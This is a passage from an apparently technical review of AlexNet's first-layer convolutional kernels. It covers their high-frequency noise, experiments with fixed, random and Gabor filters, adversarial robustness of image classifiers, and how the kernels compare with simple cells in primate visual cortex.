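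*Batch Normalization* (2015) made a much better comparison but didn't report the kernels. It trained a variant of Inception with and without normalisation and kept everything else the same. The normalised network needed 13.3 million steps to reach the accuracy that the other reached after 31 million, and its best accuracy was slightly higher, at 72.7% against 72.2%. The faster learning is consistent with gradients reaching the layers more effectively, but it doesn't show whether the first layer improved. Other, faster networks in the paper also had a fifth of the weight regularisation, a higher learning rate, no dropout and milder distortions of the training images. People who adopt batch normalisation often make such changes at the same time, so comparing even a large collection of networks with and without it would mix several causes.

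No controlled retraining from 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled the InceptionV1 case. A simple experiment would be to train the 2014 design from the same initial weights with and without batch normalisation, saving the first layer at intervals. If weak gradients left initial speckle in place, the unnormalised network's kernels should correlate strongly with their initial weights in the outer bins, and the normalised network's kernels should correlate much less. If both correlations are near zero and the unnormalised kernels are still messy, the mess developed during training.

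## Whether the network depends on these filters

The high-frequency noise may not matter, even if someone finds its cause. A network may not use a pattern that is present in its kernels, or may use it without needing it. Inspecting the weights shows whether the pattern is present. Removing only the pattern and measuring the accuracy shows whether the trained network uses it. Showing that the network needs the pattern takes a stricter test, in which the other layers are retrained after the removal and may learn to compensate.

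In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) show that a network can come to rely on filter details that it could have learned to do without. They worked with ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern convolutional network that reaches 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Its blocks contain 6,624 spatial filters of 7 × 7 weights, each applied to a single channel. When they replaced every filter in the trained network with the closest of eight idealised patterns, such as a Gaussian bump or a small edge detector, accuracy fell to 65.7%, so the network was using details that the eight patterns lack. But when they trained the network with the eight patterns fixed from the start, it reached 82.5%.

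In that second network, the placement of the eight patterns came from a fully trained network, and the other weights started from a pretrained model. The replacements also left out the input layer, which is the layer this report is about.

### Moving AlexNet's first layer to another task

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two sets of 500 and trained Caffe's version of AlexNet on each. They then copied the first layer of one network, froze it, and trained seven new layers on top of it to recognise the other 500 categories. This network was about as accurate as one trained entirely on those categories, which got 62.5% right. Freezing two copied layers worked almost as well, but accuracy dropped slightly with three and more clearly with four or more.

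As a control, Yosinski and colleagues also froze layers copied from a network trained on the same categories. Accuracy fell when they froze four or five layers. They concluded that neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had adapted to each other in ways that the upper layers couldn't relearn alone. Accuracy didn't fall when they froze only the first layer, so AlexNet's later layers don't have to develop together with it. However, the copied kernels kept all their high-frequency noise, so the experiment can't show whether the noise contributed anything.

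AlexNet seems to need something better than random kernels. When Yosinski and colleagues froze the lower layers at random weights, accuracy fell quickly with one and two frozen layers and was near chance with three. This seems to contradict Chowers and Weiss, whose deeper VGG networks lost almost no accuracy with a random first layer.

Kernel size probably explains part of the difference. A 3 × 3 colour kernel has 27 weights, so VGG's 64 random kernels are enough to build any such kernel as a weighted sum. AlexNet has 96 kernels of 363 weights, and weighted sums of 96 random kernels capture on average only 96/363, or 26%, of the energy of a given striped pattern. (Both networks set negative responses to zero before later layers combine them, so this is only a rough guide.)

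### Random and predefined filters

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, tested the same idea in whole networks. They froze every spatial filter at its random initial weights and trained the rest. On ImageNet, this lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 8.2 percentage points in networks that have a 1 × 1 convolution after their spatial filters, and by 35.3 points in ResNet-18, which doesn't. A 1 × 1 convolution takes a weighted sum of the channels at each position. A weighted sum of several kernels' responses equals the response of a single kernel that is the same weighted sum of those kernels, so a 1 × 1 layer can combine random filters into a useful one.

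They then added such layers to a variant of ResNet-18 and varied the number of random filters. With 64 times the usual number, the frozen network reached 72.46% accuracy, compared with 72.60% for the ordinary trained one. Without the added layers, the frozen network reached 37.85%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is clear.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with kernels of up to 9 × 9 weights, the gap between random and learned filters grew with kernel size, although enough recombination still closed it. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that large learned kernels vary mostly near their centre, while random ones vary equally everywhere. AlexNet's 11 × 11 kernels are larger still, and no 1 × 1 layer follows them.

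Initializing kernels with image content isn't enough by itself either. *Pre-Warm* (2026) initialized first layers from pieces of the training images, then trained them as usual. Randomly copied patches gave no significant improvement on colour datasets, but principal components calculated from many patches helped on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Someone can also choose the filters by hand. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-defined Filters*, built a version of ResNet-18 in which every spatial filter, in every layer, is one of 16 fixed 3 × 3 edge detectors. Training adjusts only how the network combines their outputs. The network has 13% of ResNet-18's parameters, and Linse and colleagues trained both from scratch on six datasets:

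| Dataset | Training images | Fixed edge filters | ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 2,020 | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Flowers102 | 2,040 | 80.7% | 73.4% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 5,994 | 53.0% | 58.5% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 6,667 | 75.5% | 73.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 8,144 | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 92.2% | 94.3% |

The fixed filters did best on the two smallest datasets, where a network with fewer weights has less room to overfit. They're also less restrictive than they sound. Each filter's weights add up to zero, and the 16 filters include eight independent patterns, the most possible for 3 × 3 kernels with that property. Apart from a nonlinear step in between, the network can therefore combine them into any 3 × 3 pattern that ignores uniform brightness. The result shows that training doesn't have to find the individual filters, but their shapes may still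 matter, since Linse and colleagues found that edge filters did better than random ones.

### Testing the fine detail directly

None of these experiments separates a kernel's stripes from its high-frequency noise. The direct test on AlexNet would be to take each kernel's Fourier transform, set the outer 52 bins to zero, transform back and measure accuracy with every other weight unchanged. If accuracy falls, the network uses something in those bins. Fine stripes also contribute to those bins, so the test should be run both with and without filtering the fine-striped kernels.

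The next step would be to freeze the filtered kernels and retrain the later layers, as in the transfer experiment. This test needs a control with unfiltered frozen kernels and the same amount of retraining, because extra training alone can change accuracy. If accuracy falls after filtering and recovers with retraining, the original network used the fine detail, but the later layers can learn to work without it. Nobody appears to have published this test for AlexNet.

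The outer bins probably matter little. In the earlier Gabor example with 12% speckle, if the photographs have a typical spectrum and the kernel's mean is left aside, speckle supplies about 10% of the variance in the kernel's responses, but the outer bins supply only about 1%. The rest of the speckle acts through coarser waves, which are much stronger in photographs. Unchanged accuracy would therefore show that the network doesn't need the finest waves, but it wouldn't test the speckle that remains underneath the stripes.

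The closest published experiment is by Haohan Wang and colleagues, in the 2020 paper behind the AIhub article on adversarial training and smooth kernels. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and smoothed its 3 × 3 first-layer kernels without retraining anything. Each weight $w_{i,j}$ became

$$w'_{i,j} = w_{i,j} + \rho \sum_{(h,k)\in N(i,j)} w_{h,k}$$

where $N(i,j)$ is the set of its eight neighbours and $\rho$ sets the amount of smoothing. Beyond the border, they repeated the border values.

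This rule rescales kernels as well as smoothing them. It multiplies a uniform kernel by $1+8\rho$, an edge detector with 1, 0, −1 in every row by $1+5\rho$, and a line detector with −1, 2, −1 in every row by $1-\rho$. The table lists these factors beside the accuracies Wang and colleagues measured. Its last two columns give accuracy under attack, when a program changes each pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range to make the network fail. FGSM makes one such change, and PGD refines it over many steps.

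| ρ | Uniform | Edge | Thin line | Accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | 85.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | × 1.8 | × 1.5 | × 0.9 | 81.5% | 14.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.25 | × 3 | × 2.25 | × 0.75 | 74.3% | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | × 5 | × 3.5 | × 0.5 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| 1 | × 9 | × 6 | × 0 | 63.1% | 17.1% | 8.6% |

With $\rho = 1$, thin-line detectors disappear completely, but responses to coarse patterns also become up to nine times as large, and the later layers were never trained on responses of that size. Either change could have caused the 22.5-point loss. A cleaner experiment would rescale the kernels, or remove the fine waves without changing the coarse ones.

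The gain in robustness is also smaller than it looks. The best result under PGD is still below the 10% accuracy that guessing would give on CIFAR-10. For an adversarially trained network, smoothing with $\rho = 1$ reduced accuracy under the same PGD attack from 40.3% to 33.7%. Smoothing helped only against stronger PGD attacks, raising accuracy from 13.8% to 17.5% when the attack was twice as strong and from 3.8% to 13.1% when it was three times as strong. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth kernels but that smooth kernels don't always make a network robust.

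### Removing frequencies from the photographs

There is a simpler way to run much the same test. If $g$ is a blur, $w$ a kernel and $x$ a photograph, then

$$(w * g) * x = w * (g * x)$$

where the star stands for convolution. Blurring every first-layer kernel therefore has the same effect as blurring the photographs, except near the borders. The stride makes no difference, because the layer skips positions only after this step. Experiments that remove frequencies from test images are thus also tests of what the first layer passes on.

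In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang divided the spectrum into bands of equal energy, five for small images and ten for larger ones, because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. They trained three families of networks on normal images, then removed one band at a time from the test images.

On CIFAR-10 and on house numbers, both with 32 × 32 pixel images, removing higher frequency bands reduced accuracy more than removing the lowest. On a nine-category version of ImageNet with 160 × 160 pixel images, lower bands mattered more. The type of network had little effect on this pattern. When the loss of accuracy was divided by how much each removal changed the pixels, middle to high bands always had the largest effect, and the paper suggests the name "mid-frequency bias" instead of the usual "high-frequency bias".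 Results from CIFAR-10, including the smoothing experiment, are therefore likely to exaggerate how much AlexNet relies on its finest waves.

Networks can learn from very fine detail without learning anything that generalises. Wang and colleagues trained one network only on the part of CIFAR-10 images above 0.375 cycles per pixel and another only on the part below. Both classified about 98% of their training images correctly. On ordinary test images, the network trained on coarse detail scored 75.2%, while the one trained on fine detail scored 10.0%, no better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fine-detail network, since its training images contained no coarse patterns. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that fine detail in a kernel is useful just because training produced it.

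### An AlexNet with only Gabor functions

The best evidence on whether AlexNet needs the high-frequency noise in its first-layer filters comes from *GaborNet*, in which Alekseev and Bobe (2019) trained AlexNet on ImageNet with those filters restricted to Gabor functions. Gradient descent could adjust each function's frequency, angle, phase and width but not individual weights, so the filters couldn't contain such noise. After 90 passes through the training data, the restricted network reached 56.01% top-1 and 76.00% top-5 accuracy, compared with 56.68% and 76.70% for an ordinary AlexNet.

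When retrained without irregular detail in its filters, AlexNet loses only about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. The missing detail may not be the cause, because the restriction also rules out orderly patterns that the formula can't describe, and a difference of this size could change somewhat in another run. In smaller networks, the restriction improved accuracy from 72.6% to 79.2% on photographs of cats and dogs, and from 62.9% to 64.0% on facial expressions. These results don't show whether an AlexNet that learned grainy kernels relies on them before it is retrained.

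### Kernels and deliberate attacks

Grain that hardly affects ordinary accuracy could still make a network easier to attack. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, a kernel's response can change by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of its absolute weights. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2019) uses this kind of sum to rank the first-layer kernels of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, by vulnerability. Adding the 12% of speckle to the clean Gabor example raises the sum from about 15 to about 21, because speckle gives every pixel some weight, including those between the stripes. The bound is the worst case for one kernel, and a real attack has to change the responses of many kernels in useful directions at once.

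Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, replaced up to three early layers with Gabor functions and attacked the networks with PGD. For attacks of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, they found:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary accuracy, standard → Gabor | Accuracy under attack, standard → Gabor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.5% → 45.2% | 4.8% → 7.7% |
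| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.0% → 91.4% | 23.6% → 30.1% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 71.2% → 68.9% | 3.0% → 2.2% |

The benefit on small images didn't carry over to ImageNet, where accuracy fell both with and without the attack. The share of predictions that the attack changed, which Pérez and colleagues stress, fell only from 95.1% to 94.5%. Their Gabor layers also process each colour separately and add a 1 × 1 convolution, so cleaner kernels may not fully explain the gains.

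A network's kernels evidently don't have to be smooth for it to resist small changes in its input. Pérez and colleagues trained one network on handwritten digits with a penalty that favoured narrow Gaussian bumps, and every kernel shrank to a single bright pixel. Accuracy under a moderate attack rose from 80.0% to 88.4%. A single bright pixel has equal power at every frequency, as white noise does on average, and an 11 × 11 version would get a noise estimate of 101%. It also has the smallest sum of absolute weights of any pattern with the same energy.

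Stripes can themselves be a weakness. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, made 1,000 random patterns by scattering copies of a Gabor function across an image. They added each to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing no pixel by more than 12 brightness levels, and counted how often a network's prediction changed. Uniform random noise with the same limit served as the comparison. These are the medians:

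| Network | Gabor patterns | Random noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 55.5% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| Inception v3 | 34.9% | 13.2% |

Co and colleagues suggest that the patterns exploit Gabor-like filters in the early layers. This is plausible because stripes that match the Gabor example change its response by about 15 times the pixel limit, while random noise that moves every pixel up or down by the full limit typically changes it by about 2.8 times the limit. But VGG-19 was the most sensitive of the three networks, and its first-layer kernels are only 3 × 3 pixels, too small for several stripes. Deeper layers may respond to the stripes as a texture. Someone could test the explanation by comparing striped patterns that match a network's first-layer kernels with equally strong ones that don't.

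### Clean filters and good networks

Engineers use the first-layer filters to check for training problems. According to Yosinski and colleagues, Gabor filters and colour blobs are so common in networks trained on photographs that anything else raises suspicion of bad settings or a software bug. But a tidy first layer doesn't show that the rest of the network is good, or even well understood, because networks trained on random labels can have one too.

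*A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2019) trained the first few layers of standard networks without labels, on many altered copies of a single image, and these layers were as good as ones trained on millions of labelled images. *CNN Filter DB* (2022) collected 1.4 billion 3 × 3 filters from hundreds of trained networks and found them fairly similar across datasets, network designs and tasks.

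Most of a network's ability develops after the first layer. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) trained an eight-layer network one layer at a time, with a small classifier attached to each. Top-5 accuracy rose from about 23% to about 80% as layers were added.

The features in those later layers can differ even when the filters are identical. Linse and colleagues used the same 16 edge filters for every dataset, then generated images that strongly activated particular channels. By the end of the second block, networks trained on flowers responded to leaf and flower shapes, while those trained on Caltech101 also responded to rectangles. They picked the examples by hand, but the examples still show that the filters alone didn't determine the features.

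A readable first layer is still useful to anyone studying a network. Its kernels are among the few weights that people can interpret by looking at them, and they help people interpret the weights in the layer above. Each weight in one of AlexNet's second-layer kernels connects to one first-layer kernel at one position. If the largest positive weights all connect to a vertical-stripe kernel at five positions in a column, the second-layer kernel probably detects a long vertical contour. If that first-layer kernel looked like speckle, a reader could learn almost nothing from the same five weights.

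Unreadable filters can sometimes combine into a readable pattern. Gavrikov and Keuper trained networks to combine random 9 × 9 filters, then calculated the kernel that each learned combination produced. With more filters to combine, these kernels looked increasingly like ordinary learned ones, though never as sharp. The calculation is exact only because the networks applied no nonlinear operation between filtering and combining. AlexNet sets negative responses to zero and pools the results, so tracing its features back to the pixels is always approximate.

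Researchers can trace features through a network's connections even when its first-layer filters are somewhat noisy. The most extensive attempt, which included curve detectors, was a long series of studies of InceptionV1, whose first-layer filters the researchers called messy.

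## How closely the filters match cells in the visual cortex

AlexNet's striped kernels look like the receptive fields of simple cells in V1, but a few well-chosen examples from each would look alike even if the two populations differed a lot. Neuroscientists have measured enough cells to compare the populations numerically, and have also tested whether networks can predict how the cells respond.

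### Gabor functions fitted to real cells

Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer (1987), in *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*, measured 36 simple cells in cats much as one would measure a kernel. They showed each cell drifting stripes at frequencies and orientations from a 16 × 16 grid, which gives a map of its responses similar to a power spectrum. In a companion paper, Jones and Palmer (1987) fitted a Gabor function to each cell's receptive field and couldn't distinguish the remaining error from random error. They concluded that Gabor functions describe most spatial aspects of simple cells reasonably well.

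Real cells may also have high-frequency noise in their receptive fields. Researchers map these fields from noisy responses, so they treat any irregularity left over after fitting a Gabor function as measurement error. The same irregularity in an AlexNet kernel is part of the filter, because the kernel's weights are known exactly.

*Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields* (Ringach, 2002) extended the comparison to macaque monkeys. Ringach showed them rapid sequences of striped patterns and worked out how much of each pattern a cell's receptive field contained. Tiny eye movements can ruin these measurements, so he discarded 37 of the 107, which left 70 cells. Gabor functions again fitted the receptive fields well.

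Ringach then reduced each cell's shape to two numbers:

$$n_x = \sigma_x f, \qquad n_y = \sigma_y f$$

Here $f$ is the frequency of the stripes, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the Gaussian bump across and along the stripes. The two numbers therefore give the bump's size in stripe cycles. Both are near zero for a blob and larger for a field with several long stripes. They don't change if the field moves, rotates or grows.

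The Gabor example used for the noise measurements has a standard deviation of 2.24 pixels and a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel. Multiplying these gives 0.56 for both $n_x$ and $n_y$, which puts the example 0.79 from the origin on a plot of $n_x$ against $n_y$. The median distance for Ringach's cells was 0.43, so a typical macaque cell has fewer stripes than this example. The cells also lay roughly along one curve on the plot, and many had blob-shaped receptive fields.

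Ringach compared the cells with the Gabor-like filters that sparse coding and ICA learn from photographs. Both methods produced filters with too many stripes and few of the blobs common in macaques. The ICA filters were also nearly identical apart from their position, angle and size. He thought it premature to reject either theory, because the filters depend on the choice of photographs, their preprocessing and the algorithm. Still, a kernel can resemble an ICA filter without resembling a typical V1 cell.

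### What a fair comparison with AlexNet needs

A fair comparison would fit the same function to every kernel and to a broad sample of cells, then compare the distributions of frequency, bandwidth, orientation and shape. It would also report which kernels fit badly. No such comparison appears to exist for the original 96 kernels, but someone could make one with Caffe's copy.

Frequencies are hard to compare because neuroscientists measure them in cycles per degree of visual angle, and a digital photograph has no fixed size in degrees. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) gives the standard setting for one family of V1-inspired networks as 8 degrees for a 224-pixel image, or 28 pixels per degree. At that scale, the average preferred frequency in the less colour-selective stream of Tamura's example network,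 0.17 cycles per pixel, becomes about 4.8 cycles per degree. Ringach gives about 4 as typical for macaque cells a little away from the centre of gaze. The two figures are close, but the network's would be 2.4 if the image spanned 16 degrees.

Bandwidth doesn't depend on this choice. It is the range of frequencies to which a filter responds at least half as strongly as to its best one, measured in octaves (doublings of frequency). For a Gabor function it is approximately

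$$b = \log_2 \frac{n_x + 0.187}{n_x - 0.187}$$

The Gabor example has a bandwidth of 1.0 octave. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, used bandwidths of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 octaves to match measurements from macaques. These bandwidths correspond to $n_x$ values of 0.56, 0.42 and 0.34. If $n_x$ is below 0.187, the response never falls to half its peak at low frequencies, so the filter is a blob or close to one.

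One network has too few kernels to measure the distribution of orientations precisely. Leterme and colleagues classed 32 of the 64 kernels in their AlexNet as oriented. If all orientations were equally likely, each of eight orientation bins would hold four kernels on average, give or take about two by chance. A researcher would have to combine several separately trained networks to detect anything but a strong preference for some orientations.

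The fixed kernel size also distorts the comparison. A Gaussian bump that fades out within 11 pixels can't have a standard deviation much above 2.75 pixels. At one cycle per 11 pixels, this limits $n_x$ to about 0.25, so coarse kernels can be blobs or single edges but can't have several complete stripes. The V1 distributions that Barbulescu and colleagues used also contain almost no low-frequency cells with many stripes. AlexNet could therefore reproduce this feature of V1 simply because its kernels are small.

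### Differences between kernels and cells

Malhotra and colleagues reproduce the picture of the 96 kernels to argue that many are unlike anything observed in the cortex. This is fair for the irregular kernels, which have no clear counterpart among the measured cells, but less fair for the soft blobs, because Ringach found many cells with similar receptive fields. His maps show where extra light raises or lowers a cell's firing but not how the cell responds to colour, so they can't show whether AlexNet's colour kernels have counterparts.

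AlexNet applies each kernel with the same weights at every position in the image, whereas the cortex has separate cells for different parts of the visual field. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021), a blog post that collects researchers' views, calls this weight sharing a crude approximation. A trained kernel always gives the same response to the same patch, but a cell's response varies from one presentation to the next. Cells can also adapt to recent input and receive feedback from other brain areas.

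V1 also comes later in visual processing than AlexNet's first layer does. It receives signals that the retina and thalamus have already processed, while AlexNet's first layer receives pixels. V1 might therefore correspond better to a later layer.

### Predicting recorded responses

Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, tested this with VGG-19, an image network with 16 convolutional layers. They showed two awake macaques 1,450 photographs and textures made from them, each for 60 milliseconds, and recorded from V1. They kept 166 neurons that responded reliably enough. For each neuron and each layer, they fitted a weighted sum of the layer's responses, followed by a simple nonlinear step, and tested it on new images. The score is the share of the neuron's explainable variation that the model predicts,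 leaving out random variation between repeats:

| Model | Explainable variation predicted |
| --- | --- |
| One linear filter per neuron | 16.3% |
| VGG-19, first layer | 31% |
| One-layer network trained on the recordings | 34.5% |
| Gabor filters plus a model of complex cells | 45.6% |
| Three-layer network trained on the recordings | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth layer | 51.6% |

The fifth layer predicted V1 best, and accuracy fell steadily in later layers. The model with one linear filter per neuron works much like a single AlexNet kernel, except that its weights come from the neuron's own recordings. It still predicted only about a sixth of the explainable variation, so even a first-layer kernel with exactly the right shape would be a poor model of most of these cells.

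VGG-19's first layer is a poor stand-in for AlexNet's because its kernels are much smaller. They are 3 pixels wide, or about 0.09 degrees at the scale Cadena and colleagues used, while AlexNet's would be about 0.31 degrees. Units in VGG-19's fifth layer cover about 0.68 degrees, roughly the expected size of the recorded receptive fields. Cadena and colleagues enlarged and shrank the images to test whether size alone explained why the fifth layer did best. The best layer shifted with image scale as expected, but the fifth layer at the original scale remained the best overall. The fourth layer came close when the images were smaller.

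The fifth layer's lead over Gabor filters also depends on how the layer's responses are combined. When Cadena and colleagues made the model of each neuron use the same spatial weighting for every channel, the layer's score fell to 45.5%, about the same as the Gabor model's. Even in the best case, almost half of the explainable variation was unexplained.

Other comparisons favour hand-made filters. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) found that filters tuned to orientation and frequency predicted its V1 data substantially better than learned networks did. Ordinary supervised training improved only modestly on random weights, and adversarial training helped significantly more. Adversarial training also produced smoother kernels in the experiment that AIhub described, but nobody appears to have tested whether the smoother kernels cause the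 better match.

The results conflict on whether a deep learned layer models V1 better than a good set of Gabor filters, perhaps because the data, networks and fitting methods differ. They give little reason to treat an ordinary learned first layer as the best available model of V1.

### Building V1 into a network

If cells and kernels differ in ways that matter, replacing the kernels with a better model of V1 should change how the network behaves. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* with networks called VOneNets. The first stage of a VOneNet contains Gabor filters, models of simple and complex cells, and random noise that imitates the variability of neurons. Training adjusts only the later layers. On a combined benchmark of deliberate attacks and common image corruptions, VOneNets beat the corresponding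 ordinary networks by 18% and the best existing defences by 3%, while keeping high accuracy on ImageNet.

AlexNet was one of the networks that benefited from the fixed stage, according to *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex*. The stage also predicted V1 responses to textures and noise better than any of the standard trained networks tested. But the artificial neural noise accounted for much of the resistance to attacks, so the improvement doesn't measure how good the filters are.

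Barbulescu and colleagues removed that noise and asked whether the *distribution* of Gabor filters matters. One version drew frequencies, sizes and shapes from measurements of primate V1, and the other drew them evenly from the same ranges. They trained four copies of each, plus an ordinary ResNet-18, on 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 categories. The averages in the third column cover 15 kinds of corruption:

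| First stage | Clean images | Corrupted images, average | Gaussian noise | JPEG compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary learned layer | 57.7% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 31.7% |
| Gabor filters, even distribution | 55.7% | 21.8% | 20.2% | 32.6% |
| Gabor filters, V1 distribution | 56.6% | 23.9% | 22.8% | 36.8% |

Evenly distributed Gabor filters did slightly worse than learned kernels on average. Only filters that followed the V1 distribution helped, though they lowered accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point. The evenly distributed set had many filters with very high frequencies and small receptive fields, which are rare in V1. Since every filter in both sets was a perfectly clean Gabor function, this is good evidence that a comparison with the cortex has to cover whole populations of filters.

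Fixed filters had a much larger drawback in the study by Malhotra and colleagues. They wanted to know whether a network would learn the shapes of objects if the training images also contained an easier clue, so they added either noise with different properties for each category or a single coloured pixel whose position and colour depended on the category. Standard networks scored almost perfectly with the clue and close to chance without it. Even those that had already learned to recognise ordinary photographs switched to the clue.

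The researchers then replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with 64 fixed Gabor filters. When the filters' stripes were at least 4 or 5 pixels apart, the network largely stopped relying on the single pixel and on scattered black and white dots. But its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was about 70%, compared with about 95% for a standard network. Some of this loss comes from using grey images and giving all the filters in a network the same stripe spacing and bandwidth. Malhotra and colleagues attribute another part to irregular fine detail that the filters removed. They see the lost accuracy as a sign that standard networks depend on information that people ignore.

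The fixed filters were less effective against noise that also changed the average brightness of each category. They remove only high frequencies, so the change in average brightness remains as a clue to the category.

Resistance to deliberate attacks is the least certain of these benefits. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tested the VOneNet first stage on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy was below 10%, the level of random guessing, at the standard attack strength. VOneNet's first stage was competitive with adversarial training only against weaker attacks. A general-purpose set of wavelet filters followed by random noise did considerably better without being fitted to recordings from monkeys. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) instead made the model more like biological vision by adding a stage that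 imitates the retina. Each Gabor filter in that model still takes input from only one colour channel, so it can't reproduce AlexNet's colour-contrast kernels.

### Untrained networks

A network can match cortical responses without Gabor-like kernels. Kazemian and colleagues reported in 2025 that wide convolutional networks with random weights can match responses in visual cortex. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, compared two versions of AlexNet with the inferior temporal cortex, a higher visual area, and concluded that the architecture contributed more than the learned weights. Passi, Kazemian and Bonner (2024), in *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex*, argue that such models don't need to learn their spatial filters.

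These results suggest that much of the measured similarity comes from local kernels, pooling and a large number of channels, before any learning. This is plausible because a fitted weighted sum of many random filters can approximate a useful filter, as in Gavrikov and Keuper's experiments. Learning could still matter for the cells themselves or for aspects of their responses that the tests don't measure.

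Calling a network "untrained" can also be misleading. Kuhn et al. (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, searched for architectures that match the brain and found random-weight networks that matched it better than trained image classifiers. The brain data therefore influenced the networks' design, even though no training changed their weights.

Two papers from 2026 show how easily such a result can change for V1. Both used brain scans and a method that needs no fitted weights. The method measures how differently a network responds to each pair of images, does the same for the brain, and correlates the two sets of differences. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained network had a correlation of 0.053 with V1 and a trained one had 0.022 when the images were 224 pixels wide. At 32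 pixels, the size used in training, the correlations were 0.045 and 0.046.

*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traced the untrained network's lead to how researchers normalise the brain responses. Under one convention, the comparison mostly reflects how strongly each image drives the responses overall, which affects the untrained network more. In a second dataset, from eight people, the untrained network was never ahead under that dataset's standard normalisation.

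The untrained network's lead over the trained one is therefore doubtful. But at 32 pixels the two networks scored almost the same, even though the untrained network's first-layer kernels were random. A test that can't separate random kernels from trained ones is poor evidence that any network's kernels have the same shapes as the receptive fields in V1.

### Cortex-like patterns in deep layers

Filters that resemble cells in early vision can also appear where a direct correspondence is unlikely. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) studied depthwise kernels, each of which filters a single channel, in networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a program to compress each kernel to a single number, using more than a million kernels of each size, then looked for groups. Most kernels resembled a difference of Gaussians (a narrow bump minus a wider one) or its first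 or second derivative. Neuroscientists use the difference of Gaussians to describe cells in the retina, and derivatives of this kind to describe simple cells.

These patterns appeared in every depthwise layer, including the deepest. The method classified 97% of the kernels in one version of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny but only 57% in ConvMixer, whose kernels looked noisier. Babaiee and colleagues left out each network's first layer because it was already known to learn Gabor-like filters, so their percentages don't apply to AlexNet's first-layer kernels.

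The 97% also includes kernels that may match a pattern only loosely. A 7 × 7 kernel counted as classified if its cosine similarity to a pattern was above 0.7, where 1 means an identical shape. At 0.7, the pattern accounts for only 49% of the kernel's energy once the mean is removed, and the rest could be noise or useful detail. A kernel of pure noise would almost never pass, since its similarity to any one pattern is typically about 0.14, but a kernel with a lot of noise could. Loose matches would fit the sharp drop in accuracy when Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari replaced a trained network's filters with idealised versions.

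A deep layer filters the outputs of earlier layers, not light from a scene, so its kernels can't have the same role as cells in the retina, even if they look alike. Similar shapes can evidently arise at very different stages of processing, so the stripes in AlexNet's first layer are weaker evidence that the layer does the same job as V1.
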